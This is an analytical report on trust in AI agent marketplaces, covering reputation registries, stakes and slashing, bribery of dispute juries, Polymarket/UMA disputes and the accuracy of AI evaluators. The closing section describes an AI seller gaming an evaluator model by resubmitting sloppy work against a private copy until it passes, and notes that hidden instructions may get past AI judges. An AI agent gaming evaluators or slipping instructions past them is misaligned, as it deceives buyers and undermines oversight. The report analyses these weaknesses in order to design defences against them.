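Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a far larger total because it counts every payment with the same type of signature, whether or not the payment went through x402. Most of its $2.59 billion total for August comes from one service that moves money between blockchains, and without that service the total is $317 million. Bitquery sells access to the data it used.

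Bitquery also found that two repeating patterns make up 83% of the payments it attributes to agents. In one, a single wallet sent 13.2 million payments to one address in 52 days. This may not be wash trading, since the recipient hardly spent anything and the wallet could belong to a real customer, but the payments are evidence of only one customer.

Regular sales are some evidence that a seller will stay active. According to Bitquery, 97% of Base sellers with at least 1,000 payments in July were still selling in August, compared with 5% of those with fewer than ten.

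### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes for the next version of the standard:

- Test whether each agent is live, and hide the ones that aren't.
- Give every tag a fixed unit and range.
- Replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, and limit each rater's influence. One rater on Base left 1,181 ratings on a single agent.
- Require every rating to refer to a payment or task that the registry can check.
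- Make influence more expensive, for example with a stake or by giving more weight to raters who have paid more.
- Group raters who share a funder or a verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

The first three are fairly easy and would prevent many accidental errors as well as the one-rating attack. Bitquery notes that x402 itself takes no commission, so requiring payment would do little to stop sellers who buy from themselves. Capping groups by funder could discount the ratings of thousands of honest customers of a large exchange. Exempting exchanges would avoid this, but attackers could then escape the cap by funding their accounts through an exchange.

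*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting fake accounts on the same principle as maximum flow, which has the same drawback for newcomers.

A few projects have adopted parts of these repairs. Nuwa's version of the registry limits ratings to 0–100, QuantuLabs' software writes revenue figures in a consistent format, and Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base. These changes help only the people who use those products. In October 2026, Xiong and colleagues were still recommending all six changes for a future revision of the shared standard. AgentBond's developers proposed, on the discussion thread for the Ethereum Improvement Proposals standard, that sellers put up money they lose if they fail, but had deployed this system only on a test network.

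### Checking another registry

A buyer or marketplace operator can run most of these checks on any registry with public records:

1. Pick twenty agents at random and send each one a small job. If most don't answer, ignore the number of registrations.
2. Read the individual ratings behind a few scores, and check that they measure the same thing on the same scale.
3. Use the formulas to work out how many fake ratings would lift a typical seller past your threshold, and how many would sink a good one. Multiply by the cost of a rating, leaving out any money the attacker gets back. If the total is less than the profit from one dishonest job, don't rely on the score.
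4. For a sample of ratings, look for an earlier payment from the rater to that seller. Don't accept a payment number in the rater's own file without looking it up.
5. Group raters by funder, setting aside known exchanges, and look for repeated scores, tags and timing. Then recalculate the scores without the suspicious groups.
6. Give the same job to several high-rated and several low-rated sellers, and compare the work without knowing who did it. This is the most direct test of a score, and none of the ERC-8004 studies above tried it.

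A registry that fails these checks can still be useful as a directory. Buyers can use ERC-8004 to find an agent and check which account controls it, but for now they should ignore its average ratings.

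## Setting a stake large enough to deter cheating

A stake, unlike a rating, can deter a seller with no reputation to lose, but only if the stake is large enough. Slashing means taking some or all of a stake as a penalty.

### The basic condition

Cheating does not pay if

*p* × (*S* + *L*) > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the seller gets caught, *S* is the stake, *L* is the future profit it loses when caught, and *G* is what it gains by cheating.

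In the dossier example, a seller paid $0.80 up front gains 55 cents by doing sloppy work. Suppose getting caught costs it 30 cents in future profit, and the evaluator catches half of the sloppy dossiers. Then *S* + *L* has to exceed 0.55/0.5 = $1.10, so the stake has to be more than 80 cents, the full price of the job. The answer depends heavily on detection:

| Chance of getting caught | Stake needed |
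|---|---|
| 90% | $0.31 |
| 50% | $0.80 |
| 25% | $1.90 |
| 10% | $5.20 |

The gain from cheating can also be much larger than the price of the job. A dossier that leads a buyer into a bad $10,000 trade could be worth hundreds of dollars to whoever is selling the token. Nobody who sells dossiers for 80 cents will post a stake large enough to cover that gain, so the buyer has to limit how much money depends on one dossier.

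### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

A seller with a good reputation has more future business to lose by cheating, but it can also steal more. Gatta and colleagues work out when the second effect is larger than the first.

In their model, a seller handles a volume of business *v*, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Volume rises with the seller's average rating and with the length of its record. In each period the seller either works honestly or steals what it can and starts again with a damaged or new identity. The main quantities are:

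- θ, the share of the volume that the seller can steal
- *f*, the fee it earns for honest work, as a share of volume
- β, the discount factor, or what a dollar next period is worth to the seller today
- κ, the stake, as a share of volume
- *a*, the cost of tying up one dollar of stake for one period

An agent that works honestly for a period earns (*f* − *a*κ)*v*, minus the cost of doing good work. If it steals instead, it earns (θ − κ)*v*, minus a fixed cost of re-entering the market.

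Without a stake, each extra unit of volume adds θ to what the seller could steal today. If the seller stays honest, the same unit adds *f* in every period, which is worth *f* + β*f* + β²*f* + … = *f*/(1 − β) today. The temptation to cheat therefore grows with reputation when θ > *f*/(1 − β). Gatta and colleagues prove this for markets where each job barely changes a seller's rating. In their simulations, the pattern stops holding as ratings change faster.

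Their baseline sets θ at 0.7, *f* at 0.06, the re-entry cost at 0.05 and the volume after a restart at 0.01. With β at 0.9, *f*/(1 − β) is 0.6, which is less than 0.7, so temptation grows. In the slow-update limit, ratings don't respond to quality at all, so the cost of good work drops out. A seller that stays honest forever earns 0.6*v*. A seller that steals gets 0.7*v*, pays 0.05 to re-enter, and then earns 0.06 × 0.01 in each later period, which is worth 0.0054 today. Stealing pays if

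0.7*v* − 0.05 + 0.0054 > 0.6*v*

or when *v* is above 0.446. The agent behaves well while it is small and cheats once its business passes about 45% of the maximum.

Without a stake, the advantage of stealing at full volume is 0.7 − 0.0446 − 0.6 = 0.0554. With a stake of κ and *a* = 0.02, a thief loses κ, but an honest seller also pays 0.02κ per period, or 0.2κ in total. The advantage therefore shrinks by about 0.8κ and disappears when κ is about 0.069. A stake of roughly 7% of volume is enough to remove the incentive to steal at every level of reputation.

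That is a small stake for a seller that could steal 70%, because the fear of losing future business does most of the work. It does much less if the seller is impatient. Repeating the calculation with other values of β gives:

| β | Stake needed, as a share of volume |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | None |
| 0.9 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0 (last period before quitting) | 60% |

A marketplace can't observe a seller's β, and a seller who plans to quit next week has no reason to say so. Gatta and colleagues suggest, as one option, sizing the stake by comparing payoffs in a single period, which gives the 60% in the last row. I would start from that figure for large jobs and treat 7% as a best case.

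Even the 60% figure holds only if every theft is discovered. Suppose β is 0.9 again, but only 90% of thefts are discovered and an undetected thief keeps its stake, name and customers. The stake needed then rises from 7% to 16%. If only half of thefts are discovered, it rises to 89%, which is more than the seller could steal.

The model also leaves out fake ratings. A seller that built its record with Sybil accounts can rebuild it cheaply, so it loses less by starting again. The model also assumes that honest sellers never lose their stakes by mistake and that nobody bribes the evaluator. Gatta and colleagues leave random errors in feedback and strategic evaluators to later work. They also assume that sellers calculate their best strategy, which AI sellers may not do. Experiments with staked warranties, covered later, test this assumption.

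They also found in simulations that forcing a cheat to restart from nothing after a theft usually deterred more cheating than letting it continue under the same name with a lower score. One terrible rating barely lowers the average of an agent with a thousand good ones, so a marketplace should not rely on the average rating to punish proven theft.

### Chainlink's stakes

Chainlink is an oracle network, a group of paid participants who report outside facts, such as prices, to programs on a blockchain. Its first staking scheme, launched in December 2022, let stakers report failures but left slashing for later. Version 0.2 added slashing in November 2023.

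According to Chainlink (2023), each operator stakes between 1,000 and 75,000 LINK, the network's token. Withdrawing a stake takes 28 days, so an operator can't avoid a penalty by withdrawing after a failure. Slashing applies only to the feed that reports the price of ether in dollars. If the feed goes more than three hours without a valid report, a staker can raise an alert. According to Chainlink's staking FAQ, every operator serving the feed then loses 700 LINK, and the staker who raised the alert earns 7,000 LINK.

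This rule penalizes operators for failing to report a price, but not for reporting a false price on time. The 700 LINK penalty is 70% of the smallest permitted stake and less than 1% of the largest. The 7,000 LINK reward for raising an alert is also oddly large. Unless another rule prevents it, an operator that was penalized but raised the alert itself would gain 6,300 LINK overall, though one operator is unlikely to be able to stop the feed alone.

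The total stake is a poor guide to what operators could lose. *Chainlink staking*, a page by the operator Matrixed.Link, gives the balances on 24 October 2026. Ordinary holders had staked 40,875,000 LINK, none of which Chainlink can slash under the current version. Operators had staked about 1.65 million. Figment counts 31 operators on the ether feed, so together they would lose 21,700 LINK from one alert, about one two-thousandth of the 42.5 million staked.

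Chainlink's FAQ lists no occasion on which operators lost LINK. Even if none ever has, that would be weak evidence that the stakes work, because 31 professional operators should rarely all stop reporting for three hours, with or without stakes. According to Matrixed.Link, only vetted operators can join the pool, so Chainlink also relies on selection, which an open agent marketplace can't do.

### EigenLayer's stakes

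EigenLayer lets people who have staked ether to secure Ethereum pledge the same ether to other services for extra pay, a practice known as restaking. Most stakers lend their stake to operators, who run the services' software. CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained* (2026) puts the money in restaking at $6.81 billion on 25 November 2026.

EigenLayer launched without slashing, as Blockworks' *EigenLayer’s biggest risk may be centralization, report suggests* noted. EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* announced on 17 April 2025 that slashing had been turned on. At that point, 40 services were live and more than 2,000 operators had registered.

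EigenCloud lets each service write its own slashing rules. A service can slash an operator's stake for any reason, including one that nobody can prove on the blockchain, and can take everything the operator has allocated to it. An agent marketplace would need this freedom, since no program can prove that a dossier is sloppy. But operators then have to trust the service, and CoinLab points out that nobody reviews the penalty rules before a service launches.

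EigenCloud's slashing documentation doesn't include a count of slashes. Services seem to have found the system awkward to use. In January 2026, matt.nelson (2026) reported for EigenLayer's Protocol Council that it had approved fixes for long-standing problems with how services set up slashing. Chaos Labs expects accidental slashes to take only a small share of the stake allocated to each service. But its risk model assumes that operators aren't malicious, so it can't estimate how often operators will be slashed for theft.

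### Who has lost a stake so far

Ethereum has a longer record of slashing, in which validators, the computers that approve transactions, lose part of their stake for breaking certain precise rules, such as by signing two conflicting blocks. Blockworks reported around EigenLayer's launch that Ethereum had slashed 431 validators in its history. The article covers research by the staking company Chorus One, which blamed human error for most slashing.

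Individual cases fit that description:

- In 2021 a technical fault at the staking company Staked cost 75 validators about 18 ether, then worth $30,000, according to The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug*. That is about 0.24 ether each, out of a stake of 32. Staked promised to compensate its customers in full.
- In September 2025, 39 validators using the SSV Network lost money. cryptonewz (2025) reports that the cause was the set-up of outside staking companies, not an attack.
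- Six validators run by one operator in a Lido programme that anyone can join faced a total loss of less than 1 ether. Lido's *[Incident] Minor CSM Operator Slashing* says the operator's own bond covered it.

Acurast, a marketplace for computing power, is closer to an agent marketplace because it slashes sellers who miss their commitments. Acurast Pulse finds that most sellers go 30 days without a slash, while a few incur most of the penalties, each in one bad week. Typical causes of a bad week are devices going offline together, a faulty app update or a wrong setting.

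If the record shows penalties only for accidents, the stake may be deterring deliberate cheats. But the same record would appear if the rules missed most cheating. On Ethereum, we can at least be confident of catching the offences it penalises, because two conflicting signatures are proof, but a sloppy dossier leaves no such proof.

Stakes for AI agents have even less of a track record. AgentBond's test system takes deposits in USDC and pays them to the client if the seller fails. AgentChain, another test system from the Ethereum Improvement Proposals discussion thread, takes a deposit from anyone who runs a computation and gives others 24 hours to challenge the result. A challenge narrows the disagreement to a single step that a program can check. This narrowing takes 11 rounds for a computation of 4 billion steps. Such challenges could make *p* very high for work that a machine can repeat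 exactly, but they wouldn't help with a dossier.

### The cost of idle money

A seller can't use staked money for anything else, but for small jobs this costs little compared with the seller's profit. Suppose a seller delivers one dossier a minute and stakes $1.10 on each for 24 hours. It always has 1,440 stakes locked up, or $1,584. At 5% interest that costs $79 a year, while the dossiers earn $105,000 in profit. With Chainlink's 28-day wait, the seller would need about $44,000, and raising that sum would be harder than paying the interest, which would still be only 2% of its profit.

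Gatta and colleagues argue that a higher stake leads even honest sellers to provide lower quality, because each extra customer brings in less profit. In the worked example, a 7% stake costs the seller about 2% of its fee, but a 60% stake costs 20%. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that still deters theft. If the cost of the stake exceeded the fee, honest work would lose money and a higher stake could encourage cheating.

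They suggest paying interest on stakes, or accepting assets that have few other uses and so cost little to lock up. A marketplace's own token is often such an asset, but it carries a different risk.

### Stakes that lose value in a scandal

Suppose each seller needs 80 cents at risk to be deterred from cheating, and stakes a dollar's worth of the marketplace's token. One seller's fraud makes the news and the token falls by 60%. Every other seller now has only 40 cents at risk, just as customers are leaving and future business is worth less. Some sellers who had good reason to be honest no longer do. The victims of the first fraud also get less compensation.

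The fall in the token's price also hurts the original cheater, whose stake loses value along with everyone else's. But the cheater could still have made a profit by betting against the token beforehand.

The simplest solution is to take stakes in a stablecoin, as AgentBond does, and accept the higher cost of tying it up. A service on EigenLayer can accept several tokens and set different slashing conditions for each, according to EigenCloud's *Introducing the EigenLayer Security Model*. If a marketplace requires stakes in its own token, it should set the amount in dollars and stop giving new jobs to sellers who don't top up their stake when the token's price falls. Chainlink's penalty, by contrast, is a fixed 700 LINK, so its dollar value falls with the token's price.

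### One stake behind many promises

An operator might pledge the same $100 stake to five services, and each service might believe that the full $100 protects it. If cheating one service gains $30, the operator has no reason to do it, but cheating all five at once gains $150 and costs at most $100.

EigenLayer's first design had this weakness. Any service could slash an operator's whole stake, and CoinLab explains that a committee with a veto had to guard against abuse. EigenCloud's *Unique Stake* describes the current design, in which an operator divides its stake among services and only the service that receives a share can slash it. EigenCloud's *Strategies and Magnitudes* adds that the shares can't add up to more than the total stake. In the example, each service would get $20, which is visibly less than the $30 at risk.

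The redesign also addressed the fear that one badly built service could harm every operator. EigenLayer's founder, Sreeram Kannan, told reporters that it had "completely cured that problem", according to another cryptonewz (2025) story. But the same ether still secures Ethereum too, so some reuse remains.

An agent seller can do the same thing with simultaneous jobs. If it does sloppy work on ten dossiers at once, it gains $5.50. The evaluator still has a 50% chance of catching each one. A stake of 80 cents per job no longer deters the seller, because it loses its 30 cents of future business only once, not ten times. The stake has to rise to $1.04 per job, or $10.40 in total.

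The marketplace could instead hold one stake for all ten jobs and take the whole amount if it catches even one sloppy dossier. It would almost certainly catch at least one if all ten were sloppy, so $5.21 is enough. This halves the deposit, but one mistaken complaint would cost an honest seller the full $5.21. The smaller stake also works only if the evaluator's misses are independent. If all ten dossiers contain the same trick, and the evaluator catches either all of them or none, the stake has to be $10.70.

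In either case, the marketplace has to limit a seller's open jobs to what the stake covers. If sellers can use the same stake on other marketplaces, the marketplace also has to count their open jobs there.

### When honest sellers lose their stakes

Evaluators make mistakes in both directions. If they wrongly slash an honest seller with probability *q*, honesty no longer avoids the penalty completely, and the condition becomes

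(*p* − *q*) × (*S* + *L*) > *G*

If the evaluator slashes 50% of sloppy dossiers (*p*) and 5% of careful ones (*q*), the stake rises from 80 to 92 cents. An honest seller then loses about 6 cents a job on average, out of a profit of 20 cents. If *p* is only 10%, the stake has to be $10.70, and honest sellers leave because they lose an average of 55 cents a job, more than their profit. A larger stake therefore can't make up for an evaluator that is poor at distinguishing careful work from sloppy work. At these prices, staking drives out honest sellers unless the evaluator is nearly four times as likely to slash a sloppy dossier as a careful one.

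Some wrongful slashing is deliberate. If slashed money goes to the buyer, a buyer can profit by complaining about good work. EigenCloud's *Redistribution* acknowledges that services have an incentive to slash when they can redirect the money. It also warns that an attacker who steals the right keys could drain all the stake allocated to a group of operators. EigenLayer fixes the recipient's address in advance and holds slashed money for seven days. EigenCloud also advises services to add their own veto periods.

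Burning the money removes this incentive but leaves the buyer with nothing. Acurast typically burns about three-quarters and pays out the rest. An agent marketplace could refund the price of the job and burn anything above it, so a buyer who complained falsely would get at most a free dossier. The next section covers how to decide which complaints are true.

*Part 2* of eth2book explains that Ethereum punishes isolated offences lightly, but punishes more severely when many validators offend within a short time, since that could be an attack. The same rule would suit a marketplace where one principal may run ten copies of an agent. But many honest sellers rent the same model, and a bad update from its supplier could make them all fail at once. The marketplace would need to check for a shared supplier before applying the heavier penalty.

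### Sellers who can't afford a stake

A flat deposit large enough for big jobs shuts out small sellers, much as a flat entry fee does. A stake proportional to the seller's open business, as in Gatta and colleagues' model, avoids most of this problem. With a stake of $1.10 per dossier, a new seller could start with one job at a time and fund a second stake with the profits from six jobs. The marketplace could also reduce the cash a seller needs at the start by holding back part of each payment until the stake is full.

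Sellers could also borrow their stakes, but then someone else loses the money if they cheat. CodeHawks' *Cryptoeconomic incentives are broken* (2024), an entry in a contest to find software flaws, makes this complaint about stake.link, where operators stake LINK that belongs to users. The entry was marked invalid, but the concern applies to any seller with nothing of its own at risk. Lenders might refuse to back careless sellers if they can identify them.

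Lido's case suggests a compromise in which the operator's own bond takes the first loss. In the dossier example, the seller could put up the first 80 cents itself, enough to deter it from cheating on a single job, and borrow whatever else the marketplace requires to compensate buyers. A seller with no money could still start with jobs that pay only after the buyer's side has checked the work.

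## Deciding disputed jobs when evaluators can be bribed

Before a marketplace can refund a buyer or slash a seller's stake, someone has to decide that the work was bad. Under ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard for agents, a single evaluator makes that decision and nobody can appeal it.

### The evaluator's power under ERC-8183

Once the buyer puts the 80 cents for a dossier into escrow, it can't withdraw the money before the deadline, which protects a seller who has started work. The seller then submits a hash of the dossier, and the evaluator decides who gets the money. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject the work arbitrarily. It can also reject the job before the seller has submitted anything.

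Because the buyer names the evaluator, a seller should check who it is before starting. The seller should also check the job's hook, an optional program that runs before and after most steps. A faulty or malicious hook can block the evaluator's approval until the deadline, when the buyer gets a refund. The standard's sample code accepts only hooks that an administrator has approved, but the standard makes this restriction optional.

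The sample code also gives evaluators a reason to favour sellers, because it pays them only when they approve. With a 5% fee, approving the dossier earns 4 cents and rejecting it earns nothing. If 40% of dossiers are sloppy, an honest evaluator averages 2.4 cents a job before paying for its checks, while one that approves everything earns 4 cents a job without checking anything. A flat fee for either verdict would remove the incentive to favour sellers.

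It wouldn't stop a seller from offering the evaluator half of the 80 cents. On the discussion thread for Crapis and colleagues' draft, developers propose that evaluators put up stakes and that the marketplace pick an evaluator at random for each job, so that the buyer can't choose a friend. Random selection also makes it harder to arrange a bribe in advance. But slashing an evaluator for a wrong verdict requires a second evaluator to decide that the verdict was wrong.

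### Three ways to settle a dispute

The buyer and seller can agree in advance on **a named arbiter**, a person or company that will settle any dispute. For example, Kalshi, a US prediction market where people bet on real events, decides the outcome of each event itself. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of settling such bets and finds that a trusted operator can correct both honest mistakes and manipulation, but has to spend time on every case. A known company also risks losing its business if it cheats. However, the buyer and seller both depend on a single party's honesty.

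In an **optimistic scheme**, a claim stands unless somebody challenges it. UMA, an oracle network, lets anyone propose an answer to a question by posting a bond, typically $750. The answer becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives as two hours to two days. A challenger has to post an equal bond, and holders of UMA's token then vote on the answer.

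This is cheap when most claims are true, and an agent marketplace could treat "I have done the job" as the claim. But the bond would have to be proportionate to the job's price. Suppose a buyer who wins a challenge gets its 80 cents back, and one who loses forfeits its bond. A buyer with a 90% chance of winning will risk at most $7.20. With a $750 bond, it would have to be about 99.9% sure of winning, so buyers would rarely challenge sloppy work.

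Kleros, a dispute service on Ethereum, draws jurors from people who have staked its token, and those with larger stakes are more likely to be chosen. *Accord* (2026) explains that jurors vote in secret, then reveal their votes, and the most popular answer wins. Jurors who voted for it earn fees and take the stakes of those who did not. Each appeal doubles the jury and adds one, so a jury of 3 grows to 7, then 15, then 31. In Augur, a prediction market, a dispute can escalate until token holders stake money on competing answers.

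Kleros had reportedly settled more than a thousand disputes by the time *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) was published. That shows people were willing to use it, but not that its verdicts were right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) found no empirical study of Kleros's error rate.

### Why jurors might vote for the truth

A juror who gets the same fee for any vote does best by voting at random, because reading the evidence takes effort. Kleros therefore pays jurors for agreeing with each other, on much the same principle as peer prediction.

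Suppose a dossier is sloppy, and each juror who votes with the majority earns 10 cents. The first two columns of figures show one juror's earnings in cents, and the last column shows the effect of a bribe.

| | Vote "sloppy" | Vote "careful" | Vote "careful" with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "sloppy" | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Most others vote "careful" | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Without the bribe, a juror who expects the others to vote "sloppy" should do the same, so honest voting is a Nash equilibrium. But everyone voting "careful" is also an equilibrium, because no juror gains by switching. Jurors could earn just as much if they all sided with the seller every time, or all copied the largest token holder.

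Truth's one advantage is that jurors can all find it without talking to each other. This advantage is weaker in hard cases, where a juror who spots an invented source that most others will miss should expect to lose money by reporting it.

### A bribe that costs nothing when it works

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes Andrew Miller's method for bribing such a jury. If jurors earn *P* for voting with the majority, the attacker promises *P* plus a small amount, ε, to anyone who votes the wrong way and ends up in the minority.

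In the example, the seller promises 11 cents to each juror who votes "careful", payable only if "sloppy" wins. A juror who expects "sloppy" to win earns 11 cents by voting "careful" and 10 cents by voting honestly. A juror who expects "careful" to win would vote "careful" even without the bribe. Voting "careful" therefore pays more whatever the others do. If all the jurors follow their incentives, "careful" wins and the seller owes nothing.

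Jurors have to believe the promise, so the seller can lock the money in a program that pays automatically. In a jury of five, "sloppy" wins only if at most two jurors vote "careful", so the seller never owes more than 22 cents. A favourable verdict is worth 80 cents to the seller, so the attempt is profitable on average even if it fails three times out of four.

### Ways to resist the bribe

**Deposits.** The marketplace can require jurors to put down a deposit and take money from it when they vote with the minority. If they lose 50 cents, the seller has to promise 61 cents instead of 11 to make lying profitable. The seller could then owe up to $1.22, and the bribe would need to succeed about 60% of the time for it to break even. Buterin discusses a version in which jurors lose more when the vote is close. But a successful bribe still costs the seller nothing, and large deposits drive away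 honest jurors who expect to be in the minority occasionally.

**Appeals and larger juries.** A Kleros jury that starts with 3 members grows to 31 after three appeals. With the same 50-cent penalty, the seller could owe as much as $9.15 if its bribe failed. But at 10 cents each, the jurors would cost $3.10, nearly four times the price of the dossier. Appeals therefore protect large jobs better than small ones.

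Buterin also considers letting the next round of jurors decide who deserved payment in the current one, which would force an attacker to corrupt every later round. But an attacker who actually pays everyone in one distant round gives jurors in all the earlier rounds a reason to cooperate, so corrupting thousands of rounds costs little more than corrupting one.

**Coordinated voting.** Jurors could agree that 51% of them will vote for the true answer and 49% will take the bribe, so that the true answer wins and the attacker has to pay. The plan fails because each honest voter earns more by switching to the bribed side, and the false answer wins once enough of them switch.

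**Counter-bribes.** *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the simple voting game may be somewhat resistant to bribery. One reason could be that the honest side can offer bribes too. Suppose the buyer promises 12 cents to jurors who vote "sloppy" and lose. Each juror then does best by being in the minority, and the verdict becomes close to a coin toss. The seller is no longer sure to win, but an honest buyer shouldn't have to pay for only about an even chance of winning.

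Kleros and UMA hide votes until everyone has voted, which prevents jurors from copying each other. It doesn't prevent an attacker from promising jurors a bribe and paying it after the votes become public. To prevent that, the system would have to make it impossible for jurors to prove how they voted, even afterwards.

**Forks.** If one party controls most of Kleros's tokens, honest users can split the system in two and abandon the corrupt half, where the tokens should lose their value. Nobody will do this over a single 80-cent dossier. UMA relies on a similar threat, that a corrupt verdict will reduce the value of its token. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what an attacker gained from a particular market and doesn't compensate the victims. They propose a second level of trusted review that can slash dishonest voters and pay the money to users.

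Buterin (2015) argues in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that designers can protect any such system from attackers up to a certain size, but a larger attacker who succeeds pays nothing. Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, possibly because enough participants are honest regardless of incentives. That is less reassuring when the jurors are agents, because a principal can program its agents to accept any profitable bribe.

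### What Polymarket's disputes show

Polymarket, a crypto prediction market, uses UMA to settle most kinds of bet. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed its records through November 2025 and found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or 1%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* puts UMA's overall dispute rate at about 1.5%.

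A low dispute rate is weak evidence of accuracy. Among settled markets on Polymarket's newest contracts, the first proposal matched the final answer more than 99.7% of the time between September and November 2025. But an unchallenged proposal automatically becomes the final answer, so a wrong one that nobody noticed counts as a match.

Most disputes that reach a vote seem to be about timing. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 54% of them, voters ruled that it was too early to answer. "Yes" won 25%, "no" 19%, and "unknown" 2%.

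Voting is slow by software standards. On Polymarket's modern contracts, a first challenge usually cancels the proposal and starts a new round, and a second can send the dispute to a token-holder vote. The median time from the second challenge to settlement was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the contract.

In September 2025, one address made 66% of proposals on the newest contracts, and the top five made 85%. By November, those shares had fallen to 45% and 71%. Challenges were more spread out, with 39 addresses making 64 challenges in November. One person can control several addresses, so the true concentration could be higher.

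Polymarket users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the price of "yes" implied a 9% chance on 24 March and 100% a day later, although there was no official agreement. Someone had proposed too early that the market resolve to "yes". Another user challenged the proposal, but UMA's voters upheld it, so anyone who had bought a "yes" share at 9 cents received a dollar.

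*Accord* reports that one actor with about 25% of UMA's voting power changed the outcome. If the 65% threshold that Liu and colleagues give for UMA votes applied, that share wasn't enough, and accounts with at least another 40% must have voted the same way. Those voters may have misread the rules, or followed the largest holder to avoid a penalty for being in the minority. Some of the accounts could also have belonged to the same actor.

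Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great. UMA had no higher body that could reverse the vote.

Since August 2025, Polymarket's newest contracts have used a version of UMA's oracle that can restrict who proposes answers to an approved list of proposers, though Nechepurenko could not establish when the restriction was in force. An approved list should reduce premature proposals, such as the "yes" in March, but it does not reduce the concentration of votes once a dispute begins.

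The money bet on a market can also exceed the cost of controlling the vote. Liu and colleagues compared the open bets in 3,029 challenged markets with the value of UMA's staked tokens at the time. In 24 of the markets, or less than 1%, an attacker could have gained more than the value of the stake needed to control the vote.

Some disputes are over the meaning of a word and have no clear answer for jurors to find. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with more than $200 million in trades on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. He appeared in a dark jacket and trousers, and the voters decided that this was not a suit. In June 2026, a $345 million market on an Iran peace deal was held up by a dispute over the meaning of "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). A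 lawsuit the next month alleged that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

Agent marketplaces will have similar arguments over whether a dossier is "thorough". Buyers can prevent some of them, but not all, by asking for something countable, such as twenty claims that each have a working source. Wen and colleagues asked four AI models to predict from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute. The models were right 40% to 57% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Disputes seemed to depend more on how events unfolded than on how clearly the rules were written.

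### How accurate AI evaluators are

A human evaluator is too expensive for most agent jobs. Liu and colleagues estimate that paying a person to check an answer for 5 to 20 minutes costs $1 to $4. They estimate that using an AI model with web search costs up to about 20 cents, which is still a quarter of the price of the dossier.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether AI models could replace UMA's voters. They gave five models 259 disputed markets and told them to use only information from before each ruling. Each model answered three times per market, and the researchers used its majority answer.

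| Model | Agreed with UMA's ruling | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen Max | 89% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o with search | 71% | 86% |

These figures measure how often the models agreed with the markets' recorded outcomes, even when those outcomes were wrong. A model that correctly answered "no" about the mineral deal would have been counted as wrong. The models may also have seen the outcomes in training or in their searches, despite their instructions. But all five date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

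A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Qwen Max disagreed with UMA on 28 markets but changed its answer between runs on only 10. On at least 18 markets, it therefore disagreed with UMA in all three runs, so asking it again would not have helped.

Using different models should help more, but their mistakes overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

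Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. AI judges' bias towards their own writing therefore extends to similar models, and a seller could benefit from using a model closely related to the evaluator's.

### Why five judges may be little better than one

In the escrow example, honest work pays better than cheating only if the evaluator catches more than about 69% of sloppy dossiers. An AI judge that catches 65% would fall just short. The marketplace could instead hire five such judges and go with the majority.

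If the judges make their mistakes independently, the majority catches a sloppy dossier with probability

10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five judges catch it. At 76%, cheating no longer pays.

Now suppose the judges share a blind spot. With probability *r* they all give the same verdict, as if there were only one judge, and otherwise they judge independently. In this simple model, *r* is also the correlation between any two judges' errors. The majority's chance of catching the dossier is 0.65*r* + 0.76(1 − *r*):

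| Correlation between judges | Sloppy dossiers caught by five judges | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | No |
| 0.5 | 71% | No |
| 0.8 | 67% | Yes |
| 1 | 65% | Yes |

At a correlation of 0.8, four extra judges raise the detection rate by only two percentage points. At 20 cents a check, the five-judge panel costs $1, more than the dossier.

Stricter voting rules also wrongly reject more good work. On the same discussion thread for Crapis and colleagues' draft, a developer described testing an evaluator made of Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Two models approved a delivery and one rejected it for lack of evidence, so the evaluator rejected the job because two out of three was below its threshold. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time and all have to approve, they will wrongly reject 27% of careful dossiers. Those rejections would cost an honest seller about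 22 cents a job on average, more than its 20-cent profit. A simple majority would wrongly reject only 3%.

A seller can also exploit a predictable evaluator without bribing anyone. If the seller knows which model the evaluator uses, it can run its own copy and keep producing sloppy dossiers until one passes. If 35% pass, this takes about three attempts on average. Each attempt costs 5 cents to write and 2 cents to check, so the seller spends about 20 cents and keeps 60, three times the profit from honest work. Five evaluators running the same model would approve that dossier too, and a hidden instruction that gets past one may well get past the rest.

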